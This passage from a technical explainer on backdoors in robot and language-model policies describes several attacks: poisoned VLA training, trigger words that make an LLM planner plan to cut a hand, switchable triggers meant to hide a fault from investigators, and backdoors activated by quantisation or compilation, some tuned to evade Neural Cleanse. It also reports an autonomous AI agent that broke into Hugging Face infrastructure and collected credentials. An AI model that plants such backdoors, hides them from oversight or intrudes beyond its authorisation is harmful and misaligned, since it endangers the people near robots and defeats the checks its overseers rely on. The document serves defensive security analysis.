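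The attacker then trains the base model on a mixture of clean and poisoned demonstrations. Each poisoned demonstration includes an ordinary object, such as a blue mug, and shows the arm making the attacker's chosen movements. Training updates only the stable modules, minimising the error on the clean demonstrations plus a weighted error on the poisoned ones. The attacker publishes the result as a normal base model, and the maker fine-tunes it.

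An ablation supports the idea that a backdoor's location in the model affects how well it survives fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues planted the backdoor in different modules and then fine-tuned each model on clean data. Average attack success on LIBERO was 95.3 per cent when they planted it in the stable modules, 42.2 per cent when they changed the whole model, and 10.8 per cent when they used the modules that fine-tuning changes most.

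Even 10.8 per cent overstates how much of the attack remained in that last case. On LIBERO-Object, the model completed 76.0 per cent of tasks without the trigger and 77.5 per cent with it, so the trigger did no harm. The formula still gives an attack success of 15.3 per cent because it compares the triggered result with a normal model's 96.6 per cent completion rate. Low scores on this measure can therefore come entirely from general damage to the policy.

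The backdoor's location can't fully explain whether it survives fine-tuning. For OpenVLA, BadVLA plants its backdoor in the visual projection layer, one of the modules INFUSE measured as stable, yet fine-tuning still removed most of its effect. This is probably also because BadVLA never trains a response to the trigger. It relies on unusual features disrupting the rest of the model, and fine-tuning may change how the model handles them. INFUSE explicitly trains a response through the vision and language modules together. No experiment has separated the effect of the backdoor's location from the effect of training a response.

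### Results after clean fine-tuning

The table gives averages over the tasks in each test, all measured after the user's clean fine-tuning. Only the last row comes from a physical robot.

| Model and test | Normal model, no trigger | INFUSE, no trigger | INFUSE, with trigger | INFUSE attack success | BadVLA attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-7B, LIBERO simulation | 96.4% | 95.0% | 3.1% | 95.3% | 31.7% |
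| π0.5, LIBERO simulation | 96.8% | 90.7% | 8.2% | 85.9% | 45.2% |
| SpatialVLA-4B, SimplerEnv simulation | 42.7% | 40.8% | 0.7% | 91.7% | 39.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Franka Research 3 arm | 29.3% | 28.3% | 5.3% | 79.8% | 36.6% |

On LIBERO-Spatial, the normal OpenVLA model completed 96.9 per cent of tasks without the trigger and 96.2 per cent with it. The INFUSE model completed 95.6 and 2.0 per cent. The formula gives:

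(1 − 2.0 ÷ 96.2) × (95.6 ÷ 96.9) ≈ 0.979 × 0.987 ≈ 96.6%

A maker that tested this model without the trigger would find it about one point worse than normal, which is well within the variation between training runs. The π0.5 model lost about six points, which might lead the maker to investigate if it had a clean model for comparison.

The hardware result looks weaker in raw numbers. The Franka arm had to knock an object over, cover one with a towel or put one in a box, and even the normal model usually failed. The trigger cut the backdoored model's success from 28.3 to 5.3 per cent, so the reported attack success of 79.8 per cent corresponds to about 23 extra failures in every 100 attempts. Parts of SimplerEnv have the same problem. When the task was to put a spoon on a towel, the normal model succeeded only 16.7 per cent of the time. The trigger cut the backdoored model's success from 14.6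 to 1.0 per cent, which gave an attack success of 82.1 per cent. These tests show that the backdoor survived, but testing a robot that already works well would give a better idea of the danger.

Zhou and colleagues write that INFUSE withstands "arbitrary" fine-tuning, which goes beyond their evidence. They chose the stable modules by measuring how much each module changed during fine-tuning on data from the real arm and on the same LIBERO suites they later used to test whether the backdoor survived. The attacker they assume has no access to the user's data and would have to guess from other tasks which modules are stable. The guess would probably be right, because the changes differ by a factor of 100 or more between modules. A maker could also fine-tune for longer or at a higher learning rate, which would change the vision and language modules more.

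### Looking for the backdoor in the weights

In simulation, INFUSE's attack success fell from 95.3 per cent to 87.5 per cent when the camera images were heavily compressed, and to 91.5 per cent with the strongest added noise. The trigger is a whole object, which remains recognisable in a poor image. Zhou and colleagues also audited the weight changes and reset up to a fifth of the modules, but attack success was still 90.4 per cent.

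Auditing what fine-tuning changed is a poor way to detect this attack, because the backdoor is in the modules that fine-tuning changes least. Zhou and colleagues suggest searching for modules that stay unusually static. But INFUSE works because these modules barely change in ordinary fine-tuning, so finding them static would not show whether the model was poisoned.

Comparing the base model with an independent clean copy would expose altered weights, so it could detect a file that someone replaced on a download site. If the publisher poisoned the original release, there may be no clean copy, and the file's hash will match the published one. The maker then has to check how the finished policy behaves, either in tests or with runtime monitors such as TMT and TrustVLA.

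### From failed tasks to chosen ones

INFUSE trains the model to make particular movements, but its attack success rate counts any failure, so dropping a cup and carrying it to the wrong person would score the same. Several other attacks are designed to control what the robot does.

The narrowest attacks target a single action. DropVLA and a similar attack, TabVLA, make the gripper open when the trigger appears, so the robot drops whatever it is holding. DropVLA has been demonstrated on a physical arm as well as in LIBERO. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested TabVLA on three models in simulation. With a visual trigger, its average success rate was 97.0 per cent on OpenVLA, 94.0 per cent on π0-fast and 73.8 per cent on SpatialVLA.

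*Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack* (Zhou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack, GoBA, that aims at a predefined goal instead. The attacker puts a physical object into some of the training demonstrations, and the trained policy pursues the attacker's goal whenever that object is present. The attacker only has to supply data, and many robot makers train on demonstrations that other people collected.

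Li and colleagues went further with BackdoorVLA, which makes the robot carry out a long sequence of actions. They poisoned 4 per cent of the training data, using a trigger that combines an object in the scene with a phrase in the instruction. In simulation, the robot completed the attacker's sequence 75.4 per cent of the time with OpenVLA, 51.6 per cent with SpatialVLA and 48.2 per cent with π0-fast. Individual results ranged from 10 to 100 per cent. On a real Franka arm, the attack succeeded 50 per cent of the time. The normal instruction was to put a blue cup on a plate, and the attacker's targets involved moving a piece of fried chicken to the plate or into a rubbish can.

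In the same simulated tests, BadVLA made tasks fail at least 98 per cent of the time on average. Making a robot fail a task is much easier than making it complete a different one. Li and colleagues also define success for such attacks as one minus the task success rate, which counts failures that would have happened without the attack. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a clean OpenVLA model failed 32.3 per cent of tasks with the trigger object in the scene.

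### Hijacking a robot with 1 per cent poisoned data

Huang and colleagues' attack, from November 2026, makes the robot pick up the trigger object and place it on a plate, whatever the instruction. It poisons only 1 per cent of the demonstrations. At that rate, older attacks tend to make the robot start the attacker's task but not finish it. One of these, GoBA, made OpenVLA-OFT fail its instructed task 94.2 per cent of the time on LIBERO-Goal, but complete the attacker's task only 35.6 per cent of the time. Recordings from another suite show that the arm nearly always approached the trigger object, and that many attempts failed later, between lifting it and letting go.

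With so few poisoned examples, the model has to learn more from each one, and training on the much larger volume of clean data tends to overwrite what it learned. Huang and colleagues first adjust the trigger object's texture, size and position so that the unmodified model attends to it. They then train two adapters, one updated only on clean demonstrations and the other only on poisoned ones, and merge both into a single set of weights. Across four models and four LIBERO suites, the robot completed the attacker's task 78.2 per cent of the time, compared with 15.5 per cent for the best earlier attack. Success on normal tasks fell by an average of 3.8 percentage points.

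The full method requires the model's weights and control of the training run, so contributing two bad recordings, the 1 per cent, is not enough to carry it out. On OpenVLA-OFT and LIBERO-Spatial, the full method completed the attacker's task 86.4 per cent of the time. This fell to 68.8 per cent with a single shared adapter in place of the two, and to 20.4 per cent with an unadjusted trigger object. Someone who could only supply demonstrations would probably succeed less often than with the full method, though an attacker who knew which public base model the maker used could still adjust the object in advance.

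The physical test used an AgileX PiPER arm running π0.5, with 200 clean and two poisoned demonstrations for each of four tasks. With a blue cup added to the scene, the arm completed the attacker's task in 46 of 80 trials and failed its instructed task in 72. Without the cup, it completed its instructed task in only 48 of 80 trials, so the cup may not explain all 72 failures. General unreliability is a less likely explanation for the 46 completions of the attacker's task, which makes this stronger evidence of control than INFUSE's hardware result.

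Huang and colleagues also tried to remove the backdoor with clean fine-tuning. In simulation, the attacker's success rate fell from 86.4 to 77.4 per cent after 1,000 training steps, and to 73.4 per cent after 5,000. Normal performance also fell, from 95.2 to 90.2 per cent after 5,000 steps, so part of the decline in attack success may reflect a generally worse policy. They tested only one model on one suite, and they used clean data to repair the model, whereas INFUSE's users were adapting theirs to new tasks. The result is still a second example of a backdoor that ordinary fine-tuning fails to erase, and unlike INFUSE, this attack did not confine the backdoor to stable modules.

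### Triggers in words and starting poses

Trigger objects have to appear in front of a camera, where someone may notice them. *!Imperio, smolVLA* (2026) uses a word in the instruction as the trigger instead. A few poisoned demonstrations teach SmolVLA, a small open VLA model, to pick up and place a Lego brick normally but to move the arm to one fixed position whenever the word appears. *State Backdoor* (2026) uses the robot's joint state as the trigger, so neither the scene nor the instruction needs to look odd. Its training data came from real robots performing five tasks, and 10 per cent of it was poisoned.

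Syeda and Elmahallawy's attacks, also from November 2026, combine such triggers and add an off switch. One version activates when the robot reports a particular starting pose and the instruction ends with a special marker word. A second marker word makes the policy behave normally even when the robot reports that pose. Another version also requires a faint pattern in the camera image. An attacker could use the off switch to hide the fault during an investigation.

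Syeda and Elmahallawy poisoned 20 per cent of SmolVLA's training demonstrations and tested the resulting model on 100 recorded frames from each of two datasets. They counted an attack as successful if the model's first predicted action was close to the attacker's target. The two versions of the attack with an off switch succeeded 63 to 71 per cent of the time when switched on and never when switched off. With OpenVLA in LIBERO, success fell to between 24 and 50 per cent, but the off switch worked at least 97 per cent of the time.

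The off switch may add less than it seems to, because training in the three-trigger version already teaches the policy to act normally when the activating word is missing. An attacker could leave that word out instead. In the experiments on recorded data, the pose trigger stays active because the policy receives the same starting pose at every time step, wherever the arm really is. A real arm's joint readings change as soon as it moves, so an attacker would probably have to tamper with the readings as well to keep the trigger active.

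A detector that looks for unusual actions flagged the original State Backdoor attack 96 to 98 per cent of the time, but flagged the two switchable versions only 1 to 18 per cent of the time. On the same data, both switchable versions were caught by two other checks, one that compares the overall distribution of actions with normal behaviour and one that repeats a suspicious input to see whether the strange response returns. The paper's introduction refers to evading all three of its main defences with OpenVLA, but this happened on only one of the four LIBERO suites.

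No physical robot has run a policy with this backdoor. Syeda and Elmahallawy make clear that their video of a small sorting arm shows scripted movements that illustrate what the attack would look like. They leave testing a trained policy on hardware to future work.

### A poisoned planner above the motors

Some robots use a language model to break a request into steps, such as finding an apple and putting it on a board, and leave the movements to other software. *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) planted a backdoor in such a planner. A general language model runs unmodified on a central server. Each robot stores a soft prompt, a small set of trained numbers that it sends with every request to adapt the model to its own job. The attacker poisons only the soft prompt, either by supplying its training data or by taking part in its training.

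A soft prompt of 64 vectors can therefore change the plan even when the language model's weights match their approved hash, so the approved artefact has to include the soft prompt.

The trigger is a nonsense word, such as "herical", that the attacker adds to a request. In tests on seven language models, the planner produced the harmful steps between 97.3 and 100 per cent of the time. The scoring includes partial credit, so a plan that picks up a knife but cuts nothing counts as two-thirds of a success, but this makes little difference to scores this high. Without the trigger, at least 99.4 per cent of plans had no harmful steps.

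Al Nahian and colleagues also trained planners with 10 or 20 triggers, so that an attacker could switch to another word if someone discovered the first. When they chose the words by hand or at random, the planner learned to treat almost any odd word as a trigger, and unrelated words set off the harmful plan up to 71.6 per cent of the time. A tester could easily find such a backdoor by accident. Optimising the choice of words reduced false activations to at most 2.5 per cent.

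The researchers ran ordinary plans in a household simulator to check that the backdoor did not disrupt normal work. Average success rose slightly after the attack for all five models tested, but success rates on individual tasks changed a lot. With Llama-2-7B, success at working on a computer fell from 96.9 to 61.5 per cent, while success at watching television rose from 4.7 to 50.8 per cent. The averages therefore only weakly support the claim that a user would notice nothing.

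The hardware evidence is a demonstration using a UR5e arm on a wheeled base, with a toy knife and a toy hand. When the trigger word was added to a request to serve an apple, the planner generated a plan to put the apple on a cutting board, pick up the knife and cut the hand. The paper gives no success rate for the physical robot, but the demonstration shows that ordinary robot software will carry out a harmful plan if the robot can perform each step.

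Al Nahian and colleagues left defences to later work. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) then proposed having a second language model judge each plan before the robot acts on it. The researchers built versions with different language models and a test set of harmless and malicious plans, with the harmful behaviour hidden to varying degrees. The main difficulty is detecting hidden steps, because picking up a knife is normal when the next step is to slice an apple. The judge doesn't need to know the trigger, and it can review plans produced with any soft prompt.

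A plan is easy to review this way because it is in words. A VLA model outputs numeric commands for the arm and gripper, so a judge that read only the instruction and the plan could approve both while a backdoored motor policy did something else.

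## Changes made when a policy is quantised or compiled

Export, quantisation and compilation all rewrite a robot's policy after training. A robot maker can therefore start from a clean base model, train in a trusted simulator and test the finished policy well, but still install a file that nobody has tested. The installed file usually has a different hash from the tested checkpoint, even when nobody has tampered with it.

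### Why the converted file differs

A quantiser chooses a step size and rounds each weight to a multiple of it. With a step of 0.1, two nearly equal weights can end up a full step apart:

0.149 ÷ 0.1 = 1.49, which rounds to 1, so the stored weight is 0.1

0.151 ÷ 0.1 = 1.51, which rounds to 2, so the stored weight is 0.2

Rounding also turns many different checkpoints into the same quantised file. If weights are rounded to the nearest 0.1, for example, every weight between 0.05 and 0.15 becomes 0.1. These checkpoints can behave differently from one another and from the quantised file, so a good test result for a checkpoint may not hold for the quantised file.

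A compiler merges and reorders the network's operations. Some compilers also time several versions of an operation on the target chip and keep the fastest, so even untampered builds from the same checkpoint can have different hashes.

*QuantVLA* (2026), a quantisation method for VLA models, reduces the memory used by the parts it quantises by about 70 per cent. The quantised policy's success rates on LIBERO are slightly higher than the original's.

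### Honest conversions that change behaviour

Other conversions reduce a policy's success rate with no attacker involved. In *When Faster VLA Deployment Changes Closed-Loop Behavior*, Islam (2026) exported SmolVLA to ONNX and ran both versions in simulation. Success on LIBERO-Object barely changed, but on LIBERO-Spatial it fell from 70 to 41 per cent. Much of the loss came from a default setting in the export tool, which cut off every instruction after 16 tokens (words or pieces of words). The instructions for five of the ten Spatial tasks were longer than that, and success on those tasks fell from 38 of 50 attempts to 3 of 50. When Islam exported the model again with a 24-token limit, overall success on Spatial rose to 75 per cent.

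Islam also asked the tool for a 16-bit version and an 8-bit version. That export path ignored the precision setting, so the two files had the same hash and neither contained quantised weights. A team that relied on the setting would have wrongly recorded its policy as 8-bit.

*VLAQuantBench* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of ordinary quantisation on four VLA models over 94,574 simulated episodes. Rounding only the weights, to 8 bits, kept every model within two percentage points of its original success rate on every LIBERO suite. Rounding both the weights and the activations (the numbers passed between layers) to 4 bits reduced the success rate of three of the four models to zero. With 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, X-VLA completed 97.9 per cent of LIBERO-Goal tasks, while OpenVLA-OFT completed 2 per cent.

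The damage can also be hard to predict. When Xu and colleagues quantised 126 layers of π0.5's action head to 4 bits, success on Spatial fell from 99 to 7 per cent. Quantising 41 more layers raised it to 70.5 per cent.

A team that is used to losing ten or twenty points in conversion might not investigate a loss that an attacker had caused.

### Three ways to exploit the conversion

Three kinds of attack use this step. They differ in whether the attacker controls the source checkpoint or the conversion software.

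| Attack | What the attacker controls | Source checkpoint | Conversion software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation-conditioned backdoor | The published model | Prepared by the attacker, but behaves normally | Genuine quantiser |
| QURA | The rounding code in a quantisation tool | Clean | Compromised quantiser |
| DcL-BD | The published model | Prepared by the attacker, but behaves normally | Genuine compiler |

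Most of the experiments used image classifiers and language models. There is no known published test of any of the three on a robot policy. The VLA backdoors from the previous section, including Syeda and Elmahallawy's switchable ones, do not depend on quantisation.

### Source models prepared for quantisation

A quantisation-conditioned backdoor is hidden in a model that behaves normally until someone quantises it. The attacker publishes the model and has to know or guess which quantisation method the victim will use, but does not need access to the victim's computers.

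The attack works because quantisation rounds many different weights to the same value. The attacker trains a malicious model, then retrains it on clean data until it behaves normally, while keeping each weight within the range that rounds to the same value as before. If weights are rounded to the nearest 0.1, for example, a malicious weight of 0.12 could move anywhere between 0.05 and 0.15. The retrained model passes its tests, but quantising it produces the same file as quantising the malicious model.

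Early versions of the attack targeted image classifiers and also needed a trigger in the image. *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The trigger worked 9 to 29 per cent of the time on the source models and 96 to 100 per cent after 4-bit quantisation. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) replicated the attack, with success above 90 per cent at 8 bits. The attack is not easy to train. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) describes a slow and unstable first attempt to teach one model to ignore the trigger before quantisation and respond to it afterwards.

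Egashira and colleagues introduced the staged version for language models in 2024. Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues tested it in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (August 2026). They prepared two translation models to swap the words for friend and enemy when translating military messages from English to Ukrainian. The quantised model makes the swap whenever such words come up, without a trigger in the message. The table below uses BLEU, a standard score for translation quality from 0 to 100.

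| Model | Version | Friend and enemy terms reversed | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200 | Source, 16-bit | 0% | 22.9 |
| NLLB-200 | 8-bit | 56.0% | 17.3 |
| NLLB-200 | 4-bit (NF4 format) | 82.3% | 17.2 |
| M2M100 | Source, 16-bit | 0% | 33.4 |
| M2M100 | 8-bit | 83.3% | 27.1 |
| M2M100 | 4-bit (NF4 format) | 85.0% | 31.3 |

The loss of translation quality might expose the attack. BLEU fell by about six points in three of the four conversions and by two in the fourth. Dardini and colleagues also prepared two small language models to shift their political slant after quantisation, and those lost between 1.4 and 6.2 percentage points on a test of political and legal knowledge. The paper's discussion describes these as losses at full precision, but its tables show them as differences between the source and the quantised version. A team with a strict limit on acceptable losses would have rejected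 most of these models. The tables include no untampered model quantised in the same way, so it isn't clear how much of the loss came from the attack rather than ordinary rounding.

The attack was much weaker when the attacker guessed the wrong quantisation format. Dardini and colleagues prepared models for 8-bit quantisation and converted them to three 4-bit formats instead. NLLB-200 reversed 84.0 per cent of the terms at 8 bits, 46.3 per cent in NF4 and 5.1 per cent in each of the other two. M2M100 reversed 86.4 per cent at 8 bits and only 5 to 7 per cent in any 4-bit format.

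The M2M100 result, which appears to favour defenders, may only reflect a model that no longer translates properly. After conversion to NF4, M2M100 scored 8.6 BLEU on a neutral set of texts, compared with 35.4 for NLLB-200. All the figures are rough, because they come from single runs, and the paper reports NLLB-200's 8-bit result as 56.0 per cent in one experiment and 84.0 per cent in another. Changing the quantisation format is at best a partial defence against an outsider and no defence against an insider who knows which format the maker will use.

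*AGENTQ* (2026) applies the idea to language models that operate software tools. The hidden behaviour in this case is a command that another system carries out before any human reads it, which is closer to a robot's situation than a bad translation is.

### A quantisation tool that chooses the rounding

*Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes QURA, an attack that starts from a clean checkpoint. The attacker controls the rounding code in the quantisation tool, for instance by publishing a package named similarly to a popular one, or by working for a company that quantises models as a service.

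A normal quantisation tool would usually round a weight of 0.149 down to 0.1, a change of 0.049. Rounding it up to 0.2 changes it by 0.051, only slightly more. A large network has millions of weights, and each can be rounded up or down. QURA chooses rounding directions that make the network respond to a trigger and, where it still has a choice, ones that preserve accuracy on normal inputs. It needs only the calibration data, a small sample of ordinary inputs that users already give such tools to set the quantiser's ranges. In the CIFAR tests, this was 512 unlabelled images.

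Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested three image classifiers on three datasets, and the language model BERT on six text-classification tasks. At 4 bits, the trigger worked at least 99.9 per cent of the time on the transformer-based ViT, 90 to 100 per cent on VGG-16 and 78 to 96 per cent on ResNet-18. The image models lost at most 1.9 percentage points of accuracy compared with honest quantisation, and several were more accurate.

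At 8 bits the steps are smaller, so the rounding direction has less effect. ResNet-18's attack success fell to 35.1 per cent on CIFAR-10. On the harder Tiny-ImageNet, its attack success was 95.3 per cent, but accuracy fell from 53.4 to 20.5 per cent, which any tester would notice. ViT's attack success stayed above 98 per cent on all three datasets, with almost no loss of accuracy. This is a reason for concern about VLA models, which are also mostly transformers, though classifying images is a much simpler task than controlling an arm.

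The trigger's design matters as much as the rounding. QURA first searches for a pattern that already pushes the clean model towards the attacker's answer. Without that search, the attack's success rate on ResNet-18 at 4 bits fell from 87.8 to 3.3 per cent. An attacker who needed a particular physical object as the trigger would have less freedom to choose the pattern and would probably do worse.

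The source checkpoint is clean, so a maker that keeps it can look for the tampering. Chen, Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing the quantised weights with the originals for unusual differences. If the tool is supposed to round to the nearest value, no weight within the normal range should move by more than half a quantisation step. But some legitimate quantisers deliberately round the other way to preserve accuracy, so their output would fail this test. In that case, the maker could repeat the conversion with a copy of the tool from an independent source and compare the two results.

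### Models prepared for an unmodified compiler

*Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) showed that an official compiler can activate a backdoor in a model that an attacker has prepared for it. The attack, called DcL-BD, does not modify the compiler. The attacker publishes the model and, in the main tests, knows which compiler the victim will use.

Compilers can change a network's output very slightly by reordering its arithmetic, because computers store numbers with limited precision and the order of operations affects the rounding. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. In the models that Chen, Peng and colleagues examined, the original and compiled outputs differed by about a millionth or less, and the predicted class never changed on 100 random test inputs.

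DcL-BD exploits such a difference by placing a threshold inside the network. Suppose that, with the trigger present, an internal value is 1.000000 before compilation and 1.000001 after it. If the threshold lies between those two numbers, the value crosses it only in the compiled version. The attacker then trains the rest of the network to give a chosen answer when the value crosses the threshold. Without the trigger, the value stays well below the threshold in both versions.

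The main tests covered six image classifiers and three compilers, each on a processor and a graphics card. Before compilation, the trigger produced the attacker's answer between 0.6 and 10.8 per cent of the time, which is close to chance for these datasets. After compilation, it did so between 96.6 and 100 per cent of the time. On inputs without the trigger, the two versions gave the same answer at least 99.9 per cent of the time. Four backdoor detectors found nothing unusual in the source models. The attack typically reduced accuracy by one to three percentage points compared with a clean model.

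In a further test with TensorRT, the compiler used in NVIDIA's robot deployment scripts, the trigger's success rate on one small classifier rose from 10.7 to 100 per cent. Two text models showed the same increase.

Some of the prepared models also worked with compilers that the attacker had not targeted. In a separate experiment, the researchers deliberately narrowed the attack to one combination of compiler and hardware. The trigger worked 99.8 per cent of the time with one compiler on a graphics card, but no better than chance with the same compiler on an ordinary processor or with either of the other two compilers. A robot maker could therefore compile and test such a model on an office workstation, see nothing wrong, and then activate the backdoor by compiling the model again for the robot.

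Chen, Peng and colleagues also examined 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, with no attacker involved. They searched for inputs where a model's top two answers were almost tied, so that a tiny numerical difference could decide between them. In 31 of the models, they found patterns that made the compiled version give a different answer from the original. This shows that compilation doesn't strictly preserve behaviour, but it is not evidence that anyone planted a backdoor in those models.

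### Detectors that fail on quantised models

Scanning the converted file for backdoors may miss them. Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, tried five detectors on ordinary backdoored classifiers, where the trigger works both before and after quantisation, using CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs. The detectors found the backdoor in two of ten tests on the original 32-bit models. They found it in none on the 8-bit models, although the trigger still worked more than 99 per cent of the time.

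Only one of the five detectors, Neural Cleanse, had worked on the original models, so it accounts for the entire fall from two successes to zero. It searches for the smallest pattern that pushes inputs into each class and flags a class that needs an unusually small one. In the 32-bit CIFAR-10 model, the attacker's class needed a pattern of size 215.6, compared with a median of 282.1. In the 8-bit model, the search returned 27.9 for every class, so no class stood out.

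Identical results for every class suggest that the search had broken down. Neural Cleanse follows gradients, which measure how a small change to the input would change the output. Chen, Zhang and colleagues note that current tools don't directly support calculating gradients for quantised models. Pandey and Ye's 4-bit test avoided this problem because it rounded the weights but stored them as ordinary decimal numbers. In that test, Neural Cleanse still found the backdoor in the traffic-sign model but missed the one in the CIFAR-10 model, whose accuracy had fallen from 90.8 to 52.7 per cent. Scanning a copy of the policy with rounded weights stored this way might therefore restore some ability to detect backdoors, but a single success is weak evidence for this.

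Even a working detector may not stop an attacker who prepares for it. Neural Cleanse flagged seven of nine image models backdoored with QURA, but it flagged none after Chen, Zhang and colleagues adjusted the trigger to evade it.

Pandey and Ye recommend scanning before quantisation, which makes sense for ordinary backdoors. But a quantisation-conditioned backdoor is inactive until the policy is quantised, so a clean scan of the source file is little evidence that the quantised file is safe, and a maker needs to examine both.

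### Removal by task arithmetic

Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, propose a way to remove quantisation-conditioned backdoors without retraining. Their method, QVec, borrows from task arithmetic, in which researchers treat the difference between two sets of weights as a direction that adds or removes an ability. Here the difference is the change that quantisation makes:

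δ = Q(W) − W

corrected weights = W − αδ

W is the source weights, Q(W) is their quantised values, and α is the strength of the correction. The defender quantises the corrected weights and installs the result.

With a step of 0.1, the weight 0.149 rounds to 0.1, so δ is −0.049. If α is 0.5, the corrected weight is 0.149 + 0.0245 = 0.1735, which rounds to 0.2. A weight of 0.11 becomes 0.115 and still rounds to 0.1. QVec thus changes the rounding only of weights near a boundary. This can disrupt the backdoor because the attacker relied on every weight rounding to a particular value.

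On ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10 at 8 bits, QVec cut the *Qu-ANTI-zation* attack's success rate from 98.2 to 0.1 per cent, while accuracy fell from 90.2 to 88.8 per cent. In another test, an attacker had prepared the language model Gemma-2B to insert a keyword into its answers after quantisation. QVec cut the keyword's frequency from 92.9 to 0.07 per cent, the same as in the source model.

Results at 4 bits were less consistent. On MobileNetV2, a small classifier, attack success remained between 9 and 18 per cent on CIFAR-10, depending on the attack and the accuracy loss the defender would accept. In one Tiny-ImageNet test, no value of α met the stricter accuracy limit, so the method made no correction.

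The published procedure also needs information that a real defender would lack. It selects the value of α with the lowest attack success among those that keep accuracy high enough, but nobody can measure attack success without knowing the trigger or the hidden behaviour. Yang and colleagues say elsewhere that the defender has no access to the trigger. A maker would have to choose α on accuracy alone, which could give worse results.

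QVec explicitly does not cover ordinary backdoors or compromised quantisation tools. It also isn't designed for DcL-BD, which depends on the order of calculations rather than on how weights are rounded. Because QVec changes the weights, its output is another new file that needs testing.

### How far the results apply to robots

Several features of robot policies could make these attacks harder. A VLA model with continuous outputs has no class labels to flip, and the robot may correct a small error in one command after observing the result. An attacker who wanted the robot to do something specific would need the hidden behaviour to last through many steps. Robot makers also mix number formats within one policy, as Xu and colleagues did, so an outside attacker would have to guess the format of each part.

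Other features could help the attacker. OpenVLA-OFT contains a 7-billion-parameter Llama language model, and the π0 models also contain a language model, so an attacker could start from methods that already work on language models. However, the language models that Dardini and colleagues attacked had only about 1 billion parameters. DcL-BD's threshold sits in an early layer, so a network with continuous outputs might still respond to it. An attacker who only wants the robot to fail might need just a few wrong commands at a bad moment.

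### Testing and signing the final file

To avoid this mismatch, a team should run its release tests on the final converted file, after every export, quantisation and compilation step, using the same compiler and type of chip as the robot. The tests should include whole tasks. In one of Islam's early attempts, the converted policy completed no tasks even though its outputs at each step had a similarity of about 0.98 to the original's, where 1 is a perfect match.

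Dardini and colleagues say that testing the quantised models would have exposed the hidden behaviour in all their experiments. That is plausible because their backdoors were active on every relevant input after quantisation. The QURA and DcL-BD backdoors also need a trigger in the input, so the converted file would pass any test that didn't include the trigger, even one that compared the actions of the source and converted policies.

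If the team keeps the source checkpoint, it can also check for tampering without finding the trigger. It can quantise the checkpoint with two independently obtained copies of the same tool, using the same settings and calibration data, and should investigate if the resulting weights differ. This comparison could expose QURA. It would not expose a source model with a backdoor designed to be activated by quantisation or compilation, because genuine tools would activate it every time.

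After testing the converted file, the team should sign it, because a signature on the source checkpoint doesn't cover it. A signed derivation record can then link the two files by listing the source's hash, the exact tools and settings, the calibration data and the target chip. The record should also state the number format found in the finished file, since Islam's "8-bit" export shows that this may differ from the format requested.

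If a robot compiles the policy on its own computer, the final file doesn't exist yet when the maker signs the release. The maker can avoid this by compiling on identical hardware, testing the result and shipping that file. Otherwise each robot runs a build that nobody has tested, and the maker's signature covers only the file that went into the compiler. Even a signed and tested build needs protection after loading, because bit flips can alter quantised weights in memory while the file on disk stays the same.

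## Swapped files and unauthenticated updates

A robot can end up running a different policy file from the one its team tested and signed. An attacker who had no influence on training or conversion can replace the finished policy in the repository that distributes it, on the server that runs it, in an update package or on the robot's disk. Whether the swap works depends on what the receiving machine checks before it accepts a file.

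### New files under an old name

Software usually downloads a policy from a site such as Hugging Face by name. If the request doesn't specify a version, the site sends the newest one. Someone who steals a publisher's password or access token can upload altered files under the publisher's name, and anyone who then downloads the policy without specifying a version will get them. The attacker may not need to change the weights. Tai's replays showed that the wrong normalisation statistics, a file of a few kilobytes, can be enough to make a robot fail.

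A robot maker can protect itself by recording the hash of every file it tested, somewhere outside the repository, and refusing anything else.

An attacker who breaks into the repository's own systems might not need a publisher's password. Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of the company's production infrastructure in July 2026. The attack began with a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's data-processing machines. The agent system then collected cloud credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. OpenAI later disclosed that its models were involved, according to Fortune (2026).

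Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models, and it found its published packages clean. Dubach cautions in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that finding no unauthorised package does not prove that the intruder lacked the access to publish one. A robot maker that had recorded hashes of its own policies before the breach could download the policies again and compare hashes to determine whether the files had changed.

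Even a correct check fails if the files change after it. When Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio, loaded a model, it sent two requests to the repository. It checked for unapproved code after the first request and downloaded the model with the second, so someone who changed the repository between the two could get code past the check. The Hacker News' *Hugging Face Diffusers Flaws Could Let Model Repositories Execute Arbitrary Code* (2026) describes this flaw and two others that the security company Zafran found in the loading process. Hugging Face fixed all three in May 2026.

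Any program that checks one copy of a policy and then fetches another has the same weakness as Diffusers, although Diffusers is not a robotics library. Such a program should download the files once, then check and load that copy.

### Files that run code when a program loads them

A program saves a policy by serialising it, which means turning objects in memory into a sequence of bytes. Python's built-in format for this is pickle. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the original objects, which can call other functions. A program that loads a malicious pickle file may therefore run the attacker's commands before anyone has looked at the contents. The security company Resecurity contrasts pickle with passive formats such as JSON.

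This makes a swapped file much more dangerous. Altered weights can only make the policy choose bad actions, whereas a malicious pickle file can take over the computer that loads it, even if nobody runs the policy.

Hugging Face created an alternative called safetensors, which stores arrays of numbers and short descriptions of them, but no executable instructions. This prevents attackers from using the weights file to run code, but it doesn't show who made the weights or whether they contain a backdoor.

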